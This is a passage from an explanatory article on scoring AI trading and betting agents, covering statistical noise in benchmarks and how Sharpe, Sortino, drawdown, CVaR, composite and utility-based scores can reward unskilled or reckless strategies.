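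*From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) applies the measure to a strategy that trades PepsiCo shares against Coca-Cola shares. The strategy was the best of 901 versions and had a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.423, so luck alone is enough to explain its profit.

The calculation depends on an accurate count of attempts, which outsiders rarely know. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) therefore logged every variant they tried in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, which tested whether AI models' readings of company news could predict share prices. With 545 attempts and 139 days of data, a strategy needed a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 per year, to pass. None of the strategies they had specified in advance passed after trading costs. They also searched two earlier quarters for conditions in which trading looked profitable and found Sharpe ratios of up to 6.8, but these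 conditions failed on the 2026 data they had kept sealed.

### A benchmark with 91 runs

In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) measured how much luck affects the results of AI trading agents. The benchmark, rta-bench-1, replays three periods of the American stock market: the rising market of 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. Six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta traded shares in 56 large companies over 91 runs. Each agent started with $100,000, could hold up to ten stocks, and made decisions after every fifth trading day.

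Two runs of the same model in the same period ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In 2026, the gap between the best and worst models' average returns was 8.7 points. If the differences between runs follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of a single run's return is about 4.6 points. Showing that one model beats another by 3 points would then take about 19 runs of each. Even those runs would only show which model did better in that market, because they would all use the same year of prices.

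Among the 26 leaderboard entries that Wang started from, the median 95 percent confidence interval for a run's Sharpe ratio was 3.9 units wide. The simple rule gives almost the same width for one year (1.96 standard errors of 1 on each side). A run with a measured Sharpe ratio of 1.5 could therefore have a true ratio from about −0.5 to 3.5.

Wang also split each run's return into alpha and the part explained by exposure to the whole market, small companies, growth stocks and recent winners. No run had a statistically significant alpha, and the largest t-statistic in either direction was 1.79. In the median run, exposure accounted for 78 percent of the return, measured by the absolute size of its parts. For example, all six models lost less than the market in 2022, mainly because they held a lot of cash.

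A single run was unlikely to show a statistically significant alpha. The standard error was about 7.2 percent a year, so an agent would have needed to beat the return expected from its exposures by roughly 14 percent a year. The average alpha over all runs is better evidence. It was −2.3 percent a year, with an interval from −4.7 to 0.1 percent, so a useful edge is unlikely.

### Scoring each decision

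A run has only one final return but about 100 buys and sells. To score these, Wang replaced the stock in each decision with a random one from the same sector, keeping the day and the direction of the trade, and repeated this 1,000 times. If an agent buys a bank share on a Monday, its choice is compared with buying other financial shares that Monday. The agent therefore gets no credit for a rise in the whole market or sector.

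An agent without skill should beat half of these random versions on average. The real runs averaged the 54th percentile. Seven of the 91 were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th, while chance would put four or five at each end. Wang also replaced the stocks in whole portfolios while keeping the daily weights, and the average percentile was 48.

The benchmark uses companies that are among the largest today, so most of its stocks did well in the past whatever the agents did. Twenty trading days after the agents bought a stock, it had beaten the S&P 500 by 1.01 percent on average, with a t-statistic of 2.8, but the stocks they sold had also beaten the index, by 0.94 percent. The random replacements come from the same list and have the same advantage, so comparing the agents' choices with them avoids mistaking that advantage for skill.

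The method is less reliable when agents gamble. Even without skill, an agent that always picks the most volatile stock in a sector will land at the top and bottom of the random range more often than a cautious one. Comparing each choice with stocks of similar volatility would reduce this problem.

More data can't correct a biased test, either, and only makes the false result look more certain. Wang tested a rule that buys after good company news and sells short after bad news. It appeared to make 0.32 percent per trade when the simulation matched headlines to prices by date, because the rule could trade on evening news at that afternoon's closing price. With the correct publication times and trades at the next opening price, it lost 0.067 percent per trade.

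The models were small or mid-sized and had no tools or long-term memory, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest agents. In a separate study, Wang gave three models accounts that let them borrow to take positions worth up to twice their money, and none of them borrowed.

### A winner that finished five rounds

Missing results can also create a false winner. In *CLQT* (Qu and Chen, 2026), five models managed portfolios of American shares for 26 two-week rounds between June 2025 and June 2026. Each model worked both as a structured committee of agents and as a single autonomous agent.

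The committee using Qwen3-235B had a Sharpe ratio of 9.82 and beat all eight simple strategies that Qu and Chen used for comparison, but it completed only five of the 26 rounds. In the others, it kept calling the same analysis tools until it ran out of space for text. It never finished more than ten rounds in any of seven attempts. As a single agent, the same model completed all its runs but had an average Sharpe ratio of 1.20, the lowest of the ten combinations. The best reliable combination, a Claude Haiku 4.5 committee, had a ratio of 3.21.

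The t-statistic wouldn't have exposed this, because a Sharpe ratio of 9.82 gives a t-statistic of about 4.3 if the five rounds covered ten weeks. An evaluator has to check how many rounds an agent completed before calculating anything from its returns.

Qu and Chen also repeated runs of one configuration and found that its Sharpe ratio typically varied by 0.42. When they removed parts of the system, such as its memory and news analysis, they found no clear change in returns beyond this noise. The variation between runs is only part of the uncertainty, because every run used the same year of prices. By the simple rule, a different year would typically move the ratio by about 1.

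### Less noise without longer tests

Evaluators can remove some of the luck by giving every agent the same random events. In a vending simulation, for example, the organisers could fix the weather and supplier failures for each date. Suppose two agents' final balances each typically vary by $3,000 between runs. If their runs have unrelated events, the gap between the balances typically varies by about $4,200. If shared events give the balances a correlation of 0.8, the gap varies by about $1,900, and the evaluator needs a fifth as many runs to measure it with the same precision.

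Card games allow mirrored deals, in which players replay a hand with their cards swapped. Suppose agent A wins $200 with a pair of aces against agent B's kings. In the mirrored game, B holds the aces and wins $150. A is $50 ahead over the two games, and most of the luck in the deal has cancelled out. People might remember the first game, but an evaluator can restart an AI agent with no memory of it.

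Poker researchers can go further with AIVAT, a method for correcting each result for luck. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, start with an estimate of how much each position in a game is worth. Suppose an agent's position is worth $40 on average before the last card, and a lucky card raises this to $190. The evaluator subtracts the $150 of luck from the agent's winnings. After an unlucky card, the evaluator adds the loss back. In simplified form, the adjusted result is

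$$v + \sum_i \left(E[u_i] - u_i\right)$$

where $v$ is the money won, $u_i$ is the estimated value after chance event $i$, and $E[u_i]$ is the average of that estimate over everything that could have happened.

Each correction averages zero, so the method doesn't favour any player, even if the estimates are poor. Better estimates remove more noise. If the evaluator knows a player's strategy, they can also correct for that player's random choices, such as whether to bluff, as they do for the cards, and average over the other hands the player might have held. The evaluator needs to know only one player's strategy, so the method works when a language model plays against a program with a known strategy.

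In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by about 68 percent, which reduced the number of hands needed by a factor of ten. Raw results are so noisy that when the poker program Claudico lost heavily to professionals over 80,000 hands in an earlier match, the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

Later tests found similar or larger savings with language models:

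- Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, report needing ten times fewer hands.
- *PokerSkill* (2026) gives a factor of 30, which makes 5,000 hands as informative as 150,000 and saves at least $10,000 per model in running costs.
- Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, found a median factor of 54 across 15 language-model agents.

Li and colleagues also warn against stopping a test as soon as the result looks good. In their simulated leaderboard, when there was no real difference, evaluators who kept checking an ordinary confidence interval and stopped at the first favourable result declared one 61 percent of the time. An evaluator should fix the test's length in advance or use intervals designed for repeated checking.

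### What carries over to markets

Agents that trade at the same time, or in the same historical replay, face the same prices, so shared events carry over easily to trading. Mirrored deals don't carry over because a real market has no opposite seat for the agents to swap into.

AIVAT needs the true probabilities of chance events, which nobody knows for share prices or football matches. Bookmakers' odds can't replace them, because using the odds to correct each bet in KellyBench for luck would also remove the bettor's edge. Every bettor would appear to lose about 5 percent of the money staked, even one that predicted every match correctly. Subtracting market exposure and comparing decisions with random ones are the nearest substitutes, but they leave in the luck that affects a single company.

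AIVAT works very well in a simulator with known probabilities and can even expose martingale betting. Each bet on a fair coin has an expected profit of zero, so the adjusted profit is exactly zero in every run, including the 91 percent that end with a smooth gain.

But AIVAT estimates the mean, so it still rewards large stakes. In the game with ten tosses of a 60 percent coin, perfect value estimates would give an agent that always stakes everything an adjusted balance of $61,917 in every run, even if it went broke on the first toss. The agent that stakes 20 percent would get $14,802 in every run, so it would always lose to the reckless agent.

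## Do the Sharpe ratio and drawdown measures remove the incentive?

The usual way to stop a profit score from favouring reckless agents is to divide profit by a measure of risk. This removes the simplest incentive to gamble, but each common measure leaves another way to raise the score without skill.

### Constant leverage cancels out

Suppose a strategy earns an average of $m$ above the risk-free rate, with a standard deviation of $s$. An agent that always holds $L$ times its own money in the strategy, and borrows at the risk-free rate, multiplies both by $L$:

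$$SR = \frac{Lm}{Ls} = \frac{m}{s}$$

The M6 investment score had the same property. If the agent pays $c$ more than the risk-free rate on the money it borrows, leverage lowers the ratio to $(Lm-(L-1)c)/(Ls)$. With $m$ at 6 percent, $s$ at 15 percent and $c$ at 2 percent, a leverage of 3 reduces it from 0.40 to 0.31.

The same cancellation means the ratio doesn't reward an agent for betting the right amount. On the 60 percent coin, the Sharpe ratio per toss is 0.20 whether the agent stakes a cent, the Kelly fraction or its whole bankroll. If an evaluator instead calculates the ratio from the final balances of many ten-toss runs, it is 0.50 for a 20 percent stake and 0.07 for a 100 percent stake. But it is highest, at about 0.65, for an agent that stakes almost nothing.

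### Selling tail risk

*Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) works out how a manager with no skill can get the highest possible Sharpe ratio. In its main example, a share index has an expected return of 15 percent a year and a volatility of 15 percent, and the interest rate is 5 percent. Holding the index gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.631.

The manager can raise this to 0.743 by selling two kinds of option for each unit of the index. The first is 0.77 call options, which pay the buyer if the index rises by more than 12 percent. The second is 2.58 put options, which pay the buyer if it falls by more than 12 percent. Pricing these options with the standard Black–Scholes formula gives the following returns:

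| Index's return over the year | Manager's return |
|---|---|
| +30% | +22% |
| +10% | +15% |
| −10% | −6% |
| −30% | −75% |

The manager does better than the index in ordinary years and far worse in a crash. If the index fell by about 37 percent, the fund would be wiped out. In this model, the index falls by more than 12 percent in only about 4 percent of years.

The trick works because the Sharpe ratio depends only on the average and standard deviation of returns. The premiums raise the average every year, while a very rare loss adds little to the standard deviation. Selling the calls also gives up the largest gains, which lowers the standard deviation.

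Goetzmann and colleagues cite a press account of Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that boasted of the highest Sharpe ratio in its industry in 1998. Its strategy appears to have included selling put options on share indices. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

A later paper by the same four researchers, *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007), found that gaming can substantially affect popular measures even when trading is expensive. Deposit rules may be a bigger obstacle to gaming than trading costs. *Option Strategies* finds that selling options earns very high Sharpe ratios, but that demands for larger deposits force sellers out of their positions just when they are losing money. A simulator that doesn't demand such deposits makes this gamble easier than in a real market.

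### Changing risk after a good or bad start

Leverage cancels out of the Sharpe ratio only if it stays the same throughout the test. An agent that knows its results so far can raise its ratio by changing its leverage.

Let $x_h$ be the agent's average return above the risk-free rate so far, $S_h$ its Sharpe ratio so far, and $S$ the ratio it expects from now on. Goetzmann and colleagues show that if $x_h$ is positive, the agent should choose its leverage so that its expected future return is

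$$x_f = x_h\,\frac{1+1/S_h^2}{1+1/S^2}$$

If $x_h$ is zero or negative, more leverage always raises the expected ratio.

Suppose an agent's strategy earns an average of 2 percent a month with a standard deviation of 4 percent, so $S$ is 0.5. The test lasts a year, and the monthly returns in the first six months also had a standard deviation of 4 percent. The table shows the agent's monthly Sharpe ratio for the whole year if the second half goes as expected.

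| Average monthly return so far | Best leverage from now on | Ratio if leverage stays at 1 | Ratio with best leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4% | 0.8 | 0.728 | 0.734 |
| +1% | 1.7 | 0.372 | 0.386 |
| −2% | As high as possible | 0 | Up to 0.333 |

The adjustment has little effect after a profitable start but a large one after a losing start, because the large returns in the second half outweigh the small ones in the first. Even a leverage of 5 raises the ratio in the last row from 0 to 0.256.

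An agent with no skill has a similar reason to gamble. If it lost an average of 2 percent a month in the first half of the year and keeps its leverage at 1, it has about an 11 percent chance of finishing the year with a positive Sharpe ratio. Raising its leverage to 5 increases that chance to about 40 percent.

An agent can also plan these changes from the start. In *Implications of Sharpe Ratio as a Performance Measure in Multi-Period Settings*, Cvitanić, Lazrak and Wang (2007) consider a stock that has a 60 percent chance of rising 10 percent each quarter and otherwise falls 10 percent. An investor wants the highest Sharpe ratio for the year's total return, calculated over all possible outcomes.

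The best plan starts with 109 percent of the investor's money in the stock. The share falls to 44 percent after three winning quarters and rises to 314 percent after three losing ones. After those three losses, the investor has lost about 40 percent of the money and is borrowing to hold a position more than three times as large as what remains. This looks much like martingale betting, yet its Sharpe ratio is 0.421, compared with 0.394 for an investor who keeps exactly 100 percent in the stock.

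Cvitanić and colleagues also offer this as an explanation for why some mutual funds seemed to take more risk after a poor first half of the year. Managers seeking a high Sharpe ratio would take more risk after a poor start even if they had no rivals.

### Rare large wins

The Sharpe ratio can also give a skilled agent a low score, because it treats an unusually large gain as risk. Goetzmann and colleagues imagined an analyst who always knows which half of the companies in an industry will have the better year, buys those, and sells the rest short. With money spread equally across industries, this strategy would have returned an average of 64 percent a year between 1981 and 1999, and never less than 46 percent.

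Nobody could really do this, but the Sharpe ratio is only 4.26. If the analyst had thrown away any return above 46 percent each year, the return would have been the same every year and the ratio would have been infinite.

The Sortino ratio deals with this by counting only losses as risk:

$$\text{Sortino ratio} = \frac{\bar r}{\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\min(r_t,0)^2}}$$

where $r_t$ is the return in period $t$ above the risk-free rate and $\bar r$ is the average of these returns. Suppose one agent loses 1 percent in eleven months of the year and gains 40 percent in the other, while a second agent alternates between gaining 3 percent and losing 1 percent. With a risk-free rate of zero, the two measures rank them in opposite orders:

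| | Gain over the year | Monthly Sharpe ratio | Monthly Sortino ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large win | 25% | 0.21 | 2.5 |
| Steady gains | 12% | 0.50 | 1.4 |

If the large win came from skill, the Sortino ratio is the better measure. But an agent without skill can produce the same record by spending 1 percent of its money each month on a fair bet with a 1-in-41 chance of a 40 percent gain. Such an agent has about a 26 percent chance of winning at least once in a year. With ten such agents, the chance that at least one gets a Sortino ratio of 2.5 or more is 95 percent. So the Sortino ratio is fairer to agents that win rarely but through skill, but it also makes lottery strategies more attractive.

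Like the Sharpe ratio, it doesn't change with constant leverage and is infinite for a martingale bettor that hasn't failed yet.

### Drawdown and agents that barely trade

Maximum drawdown is the largest percentage fall from a previous high:

$$MDD = \max_t \frac{H_t - V_t}{H_t}$$

where $V_t$ is the balance at time $t$ and $H_t$ is the highest balance up to then. It discourages oversized bets directly, since an agent that loses half its bankroll on one bet has a drawdown of at least 50 percent even if it later wins the money back.

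Maximum drawdown records only the worst fall in an agent's balance. If the balance drops from $10,000 to $7,000 and then recovers, the agent can risk another $3,000 without making its drawdown worse. An agent that never bets also has a perfect drawdown of zero.

Scoring an agent on its return divided by its maximum drawdown (the Calmar ratio, if the return is yearly) gives it some reason to make money. Larger positions raise both the return and the drawdown, so moderate leverage changes the ratio little. However, an agent that makes one tiny profit and stops has an infinite ratio because its drawdown is zero.

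Something close to this happened in Agent Market Arena, a benchmark that Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) describe in *When Agents Trade*. They combined four agent designs with five language models and had each agent make one decision a day about Tesla shares, BioMarin shares, bitcoin and ether. The benchmark lists return, volatility, Sharpe ratio and maximum drawdown in separate columns and doesn't combine them. These are some of the bitcoin results for August and September 2025:

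| Agent | Return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| TradeAgent with Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.02% | 1.33 | 5.83% |
| Buying and holding bitcoin | 0.66% | 0.28 | 11.95% |
| DeepFundAgent with GPT-4.1 | 0.44% | 2.45 | 0% |
| DeepFundAgent with Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 0 | 0% |

TradeAgent made the most money, but DeepFundAgent with GPT-4.1 had the highest Sharpe ratio of any agent trading bitcoin. Its record matches what a single profitable day would produce. If an agent gains $g$ on one of $n$ days and holds nothing on the others, its average daily return is $g/n$ and the standard deviation is $g/\sqrt n$. The daily Sharpe ratio is therefore $1/\sqrt n$, however small the gain.

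The benchmark's yearly figures imply about 42 days of returns. If an agent made money on one of those days and had zero return on the rest, its daily Sharpe ratio would be $1/\sqrt{42}$, which converts to a yearly ratio of 2.45. The reported volatility of 1.08 percent also fits one winning day. A version of DeepFundAgent that followed the majority vote of the five models lost 0.54 percent and had a ratio of −2.45, as one losing day would produce. Qian and colleagues take the ratio of 2.45 as a sign that the agent's memory helps it adapt to a volatile market, but one winning day can't show that.

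The ranking on Tesla shares depended on the measure too. Buying and holding made 46.9 percent, more than any agent. InvestorAgent with GPT-4.1 made 40.8 percent but had a higher Sharpe ratio (6.47 against 6.00) and a smaller drawdown (4.4 percent against 6.3 percent).

### The average of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. If $r_q$ is the return that separates the worst share $q$ from the rest,

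$$CVaR_q = -E[\,r \mid r \le r_q\,]$$

CVaR measures how bad the extreme losses are, which the standard deviation does not. *Tail Risk and Short-Term Capital Management*, a set of course notes, analyses a fund that sells put options every month. The fund's annual Sharpe ratio was about 1.5, which looks very good, but its CVaR, the average loss in the worst 1 percent of months, was 37.2 percent. Even the CVaR figure leaves out the periods when the fund had gone bust.

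CVaR can reveal a rare loss only if the loss is in the data. Over very many runs of 100 martingale cycles, the worst 5 percent lose nearly everything. With 20 runs, the worst 5 percent is a single run, and there is a 14 percent chance that none of the 20 fails. If none fails, the evaluator would report a 9.8 percent profit even for the worst run.

CVaR also does little to discourage small lottery bets. The agent that spends 1 percent of its money each month on a bet that rarely wins never loses more than 1 percent in a month. Like maximum drawdown, CVaR on its own gives a perfect score to an agent that does nothing.

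### A composite score

Since each measure has a weakness, a benchmark can average several of them. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *STOCKBENCH*, had 13 models trade 20 large American stocks over 82 trading days in 2025. Each started with $100,000, and the results are averages of three runs. The ranking uses z-scores, which show how many standard deviations a result is above or below the average of the field:

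$$\text{score} = \frac{z(\text{return}) - z(\text{drawdown}) + z(\text{Sortino ratio})}{3}$$

| Published rank | Model | Sortino ratio | Maximum drawdown | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kimi K2 | 0.0420 | 11.8% | 1.9% |
| 2 | Qwen3-235B Instruct | 0.0299 | 11.2% | 2.4% |
| 3 | GLM-4.5 | 0.0295 | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| 4 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 0.0309 | 14.9% | 2.5% |
| 5 | OpenAI o3 | 0.0267 | 13.2% | 1.9% |
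| 12 | Equal amounts of all 20 stocks | 0.0155 | 15.2% | 0.4% |

A different model comes first on each of return, drawdown and Sortino ratio. Qwen3-235B Thinking made the most money but ranks fourth because of its large drawdown. Applying the formula to the published figures puts it sixth, behind o3 and a smaller Qwen model. The differences in return are also small compared with the luck involved. Only 0.6 percentage points separate the five models in the table, while Kimi's return typically varied by 1.7 points between runs.

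A composite score doesn't necessarily remove the advantage of doing nothing. Suppose another agent in StockBench had kept its $100,000 in cash. Its return and drawdown would be zero. Its Sortino ratio would be undefined, but we can count it as zero, as Agent Market Arena did with the Sharpe ratio of its idle agent. The StockBench formula would then rank the agent fifth out of 15, ahead of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.

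Adding this idle agent would also move Qwen3-235B Thinking from sixth to fourth, ahead of o3, even though neither model's results would change. The idle agent's zero drawdown would greatly widen the spread of drawdowns, so differences in drawdown between the other models would count for less. A developer could change the order of other entrants by submitting an agent that never trades.

### When raw and risk-adjusted rankings agree

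Adjusting for risk doesn't always change the models' ranking much. In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), ten models competed to earn "karma", a simulated count of upvotes, by choosing memes to post. Some memes were harmful, such as those with slurs or false claims about a public figure. The simulation removed these posts 30 percent of the time and imposed a penalty. The risk-adjusted score was the average gain per round divided by its standard deviation.

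| Model | Final karma | Harmful choices | Risk-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 74,309 | 21.7% | 2.27 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71,752 | 21.7% | 1.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68,781 | 23.3% | 2.44 |
| Mistral Large | 54,465 | 50.0% | 0.72 |
| Gemma3-12B | 39,939 | 87.5% | 0.35 |
| Gemma3-27B | 32,465 | 91.7% | 0.27 |

The same three models lead on both measures, though in a different order, and the bottom four of the ten keep the same places. Sakib and colleagues conclude that the risk-adjusted view reinforces the raw ranking. But that agreement depends on the game. The best harmful meme earned about half as much on average as the best harmless one, so the risky choice was also less profitable. When a risky choice has the higher expected profit, as staking everything on the 60 percent coin does, the two rankings can differ completely.

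A risk-adjusted score can also be misleading if it leaves out losses. In the version of MemeEconomy where each model played alone, Sakib and colleagues calculated the score only from rounds without a removal, because they thought random removals obscured the quality of the decisions. In the condition without pressure to survive, Gemma3-12B had the highest risk-adjusted score of the ten models, even though it also had the highest removal rate, 36 percent, and the second-lowest return.

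## Which scores penalise gambling and still show skill?

A score that shows skill without rewarding gambling must meet two requirements. An agent without an edge must not be able to raise its expected score by adding risk, and a more skilled agent must score higher than a less skilled or idle one, provided both size their bets sensibly.

Maximum drawdown penalises gambling but doesn't show skill, because an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score. Mean profit doesn't show skill either. Suppose one agent calls a coin correctly 55 percent of the time and stakes its whole balance on each of ten tosses, while another is right 60 percent of the time and stakes the Kelly fraction. If both start with $10,000, the weaker forecaster has a mean final balance of $25,937 and the stronger one $14,802, even though the weaker forecaster goes broke in 99.7 percent of runs.

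### The manipulation-proof measure

Goetzmann, Spiegel, Ingersoll and Welch showed that, under certain conditions, there is a score that uninformed investors can't game, and that it looks like an average of a power utility function over the history of returns. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, lists four conditions. The score must be a single number, and it must depend on percentage returns, not on the size of the account. Informed investors, but not uninformed ones, must be able to raise their score by moving away from a benchmark portfolio. Finally, the score must be consistent with how markets price risk in equilibrium.

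These conditions largely determine the formula. Let $x_t = (1+r_t)/(1+r_{f,t})$ be the growth of the account in period $t$ compared with a risk-free deposit. The score assigns a value $u(x_t)$ to each period and averages the values.

The function $u$ has to rise with $x$, so that more money always counts for more. It also has to be concave, which means that each extra dollar adds less than the one before. A fair bet then lowers the expected score, because the possible gain adds less than the possible loss takes away. Valuing each period separately removes the trick of changing risk after a good or bad start, since a loss in June no longer makes a large position in December more attractive. And a power function makes the best share to stake the same for small and large accounts:

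$$u(x) = \frac{x^{1-\rho}}{1-\rho}$$

The setting $\rho$ is the degree of risk aversion. A higher value penalises losses more heavily.

An average of such values is hard to read, so the last step converts it into a growth rate. Suppose each period lasts $\Delta t$ years. A deposit that steadily beats the risk-free rate by $\Theta$ a year has $x = e^{\Theta\Delta t}$ in every period. Setting its value equal to the agent's average and solving for $\Theta$ gives

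$$\Theta = \frac{1}{(1-\rho)\,\Delta t}\,\ln\!\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t^{\,1-\rho}\right)$$

where $T$ is the number of periods. A score of 0.05 means that the agent's record is worth as much as a safe deposit paying 5 percentage points above the risk-free rate.

At $\rho = 1$ the formula divides zero by zero, but it has a limit. When $\rho$ is close to 1, $x^{1-\rho}$ is approximately $1 + (1-\rho)\ln x$. The logarithm of the average is then approximately $(1-\rho)$ times the average of $\ln x_t$, and the factor $(1-\rho)$ cancels:

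$$\Theta \to \frac{1}{T\,\Delta t}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln x_t$$

This is log growth per year above the risk-free rate, the quantity that Kelly's rule maximises. *Optimal Portfolio with Power Utility of Absolute and Relative Wealth* (Sarantsev, 2021) also treats logarithmic utility as the limit of power utility. Ranking agents by the geometric mean on the Vending-Bench leaderboard is the same as ranking them by average log growth.

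In a market that rewards risk, the choice of $\rho$ matters even for unskilled agents. Rácz gives a formula for the $\rho$ at which an uninformed investor does best by holding the benchmark. It is approximately the benchmark's excess drift divided by its squared volatility, or 1.25 for an excess drift of 5 percent and a volatility of 20 percent. Log growth uses $\rho = 1$, so in that market an unskilled agent could raise its score slightly by borrowing a quarter of its own money to buy more of the index. Bets at fair or unfavourable odds don't reward risk, so any $\rho$ above zero meets the first requirement there.

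### Six agents compared

The table applies four measures to the game with ten tosses of a 60 percent coin. It also includes the martingale bettor from earlier, which attempts 100 winning cycles on a fair coin. Each agent starts with $10,000.

| Agent | Mean final balance | Median final balance | Expected log growth | Chance of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | $10,000 | $10,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Stakes 10% | $12,190 | $11,623 | 0.150 | 37% |
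| Stakes 20% | $14,802 | $12,231 | 0.201 | 37% |
| Stakes 40% | $21,589 | $9,758 | −0.024 | 62% |
| Stakes everything | $61,917 | $0 | −∞ | 99.4% |
| Martingale, fair coin | $10,000 | $10,978 | −∞ | 9% |

Log growth ranks the 20 percent bettor first and the 10 percent bettor second. The 40 percent bettor scores slightly below the idle agent, which is reasonable because its stakes are so large that they waste its edge. The chance of a loss doesn't distinguish between the 10 and 20 percent bettors, and it ranks the martingale bettor above both.

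The median ranks the five coin bettors in the same order as log growth. This agreement is partly a coincidence of this game, because the median run has six wins, exactly the expected number. But the median puts the martingale bettor, which has no edge, ahead of the idle agent.

The martingale bettor's expected log growth is minus infinity because one run in 1,024 loses everything in the first cycle. Even without those runs, its average log growth would be about −0.22.

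### What "manipulation-proof" promises

The name refers to the expected score, which an agent without information can't raise by rearranging its bets. But an evaluator calculates the score from a limited number of returns, and a disaster that hasn't happened yet doesn't lower it.

The martingale bettor finishes with a log growth of 0.093 in 91 percent of runs. In 61 percent of five-run tests, all five runs end this way, and the evaluator would rank the bettor above the idle agent. The bettor's expected score is far lower, but the balances in these tests don't show this.

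Lo's imaginary seller of crash insurance would also get a misleadingly high score on this measure. The fund's published average return and Sharpe ratio imply a score of roughly 33 percent a year, compared with about 10 percent for the S&P 500, assuming an interest rate of 5 percent a year and a setting of 3.

Rácz describes a check called the doubt ratio, which compares the scores at settings of 2 and 3:

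$$DR = \frac{\Theta(2)}{\Theta(2)-\Theta(3)} + 2$$

When a record is very smooth, greater risk aversion hardly lowers its score, so the ratio becomes very large. Brown and co-authors (2010) found ratios significantly above 150 in 34 of 1,710 hedge funds, and other statistical tests also flagged 80 percent of the 34. This check would catch a surviving martingale bettor, whose ratio is infinite. The crash-insurance fund has a ratio of only about 19, because its returns in ordinary months varied enough to look natural.

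A high setting doesn't help either, because it increases the penalty only for losses in the record.

Log growth has one advantage over the higher settings. It depends only on the first and last balance of a run, so an agent gains nothing by hiding what happened in between. At a setting of 3, by contrast, a smoother path to the same final balance gets a higher score.

### Ruined runs and floors

A ruined run has a log growth of minus infinity, which outweighs any number of good runs. MacKay (2025) points out in *Who has the best probabilities?* that this is sometimes accurate, since a gambler who has lost the whole bank can't keep betting. But it also makes one ruined run look as bad as three, as it did in KellyBench.

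The obvious fix is a floor, which counts every balance below some level as that level. The choice of level can decide the ranking. Kimi K2.5 ranked above Gemini 3.1 Pro on KellyBench when a ruined run counted as a penny. If a ruined run counts as a tenth of the starting bankroll, Gemini ranks higher, with an average log growth of about −1.5, compared with about −2.0 for Kimi. The order changes at a floor of roughly 1 percent of the starting bankroll.

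A floor also makes gambling worthwhile again for agents close to it. Suppose the floor is $100 and an agent without an edge has $150 left of its $10,000. If it stops there, its log growth is −4.20. If it instead makes a fair bet that leaves it with either $272 or nothing, it wins 55 percent of the time and its expected score rises to −4.05, because a balance of zero is scored as $100. At fair odds, gambling can raise the expected score whenever the balance is below $e$ (about 2.72) times the floor.

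When the floor is above 37 percent of the starting bankroll, gambling raises an agent's expected score from the first bet. With a floor of $5,000, an agent with no edge that tries to turn $10,000 into $13,591 succeeds 74 percent of the time. Its expected log growth is about +0.04, compared with zero for an idle agent.

Adding a small fixed sum to every balance before taking the logarithm works better. If the sum is $100, a ruined run scores ln(100/10,100), or −4.6. The score is concave at every balance from zero up, so a fair bet never raises the expected score.

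The added sum encourages agents with an edge to stake more. *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy* (Viswanathan, 2016) analyses the same effect for people in the coin experiment who had money outside the game. For someone with logarithmic utility, this money can make it rational to stake a larger share of the bankroll, up to all of it. On the last toss of a 60 percent coin, the best stake is 20 percent of the total, including the outside money. Adding $100 to a $10,000 balance raises the stake from $2,000 to $2,020, and adding $40,000 raises it to the full $10,000.

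### The setting is a preference

Users of the measure normally choose a $\rho$ between 2 and 4. Rácz reports that Ingersoll and his co-authors justified this range on the grounds that it corresponds to portfolios with leverage between 1.75 and 0.75, which covers most of the funds they wanted to rank.

In the coin game, the choice changes which agent comes first. The next table shows the guaranteed final balance that would earn the same score as each agent's play. It counts each ten-toss run as one period and averages over very many runs.

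| Agent | $\rho=1$ (log growth) | $\rho=2$ | $\rho=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Stakes 10% | $11,623 | $11,069 | $10,532 |
| Stakes 20% | $12,231 | $10,000 | $8,154 |
| Stakes 40% | $9,758 | $4,026 | $1,749 |

At a setting of 2, the Kelly bettor ties with an agent that does nothing, and at 3 it scores well below that agent. The best stake is 20 percent at a setting of 1, 10 percent at 2 and about 7 percent at 3. An evaluator who chooses a setting above 1 therefore has to tell the agents what it is, or a skilled agent that follows Kelly's rule can score no better than an idle one, or even worse.

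The correct setting depends on how much risk the owner of the money wants to take, so no experiment can determine it. Samuelson made the same objection to Kelly's rule. Log growth is a convenient default because it directly measures long-run growth, but an owner with one small account may reasonably want more caution.

The setting also has no effect on a single return. With one period, the power and the logarithm cancel out, so the formula gives log growth for any $\rho$. An evaluator who wants a stricter penalty needs several periods or runs.

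### The median, the low percentile and the worst run

An evaluator could avoid utility functions by running each agent many times and reporting a poor or typical result. The 10th percentile, for example, is the balance that an agent falls below in a tenth of its runs.

| Agent | 10th percentile of final balance |
|---|---|
| Martingale, fair coin | $10,978 |
| Idle | $10,000 |
| Stakes 10% | $7,781 |
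| Stakes 20% | $5,436 |
| Stakes 40% | $1,792 |
| Stakes everything | $0 |

The martingale bettor comes first because it fails in 9.3 percent of runs, just under the 10 percent that this score leaves out. The idle agent comes second, ahead of every agent with an edge. Scoring each agent by the worst of five runs typically gives the same balances and therefore the same ranking.

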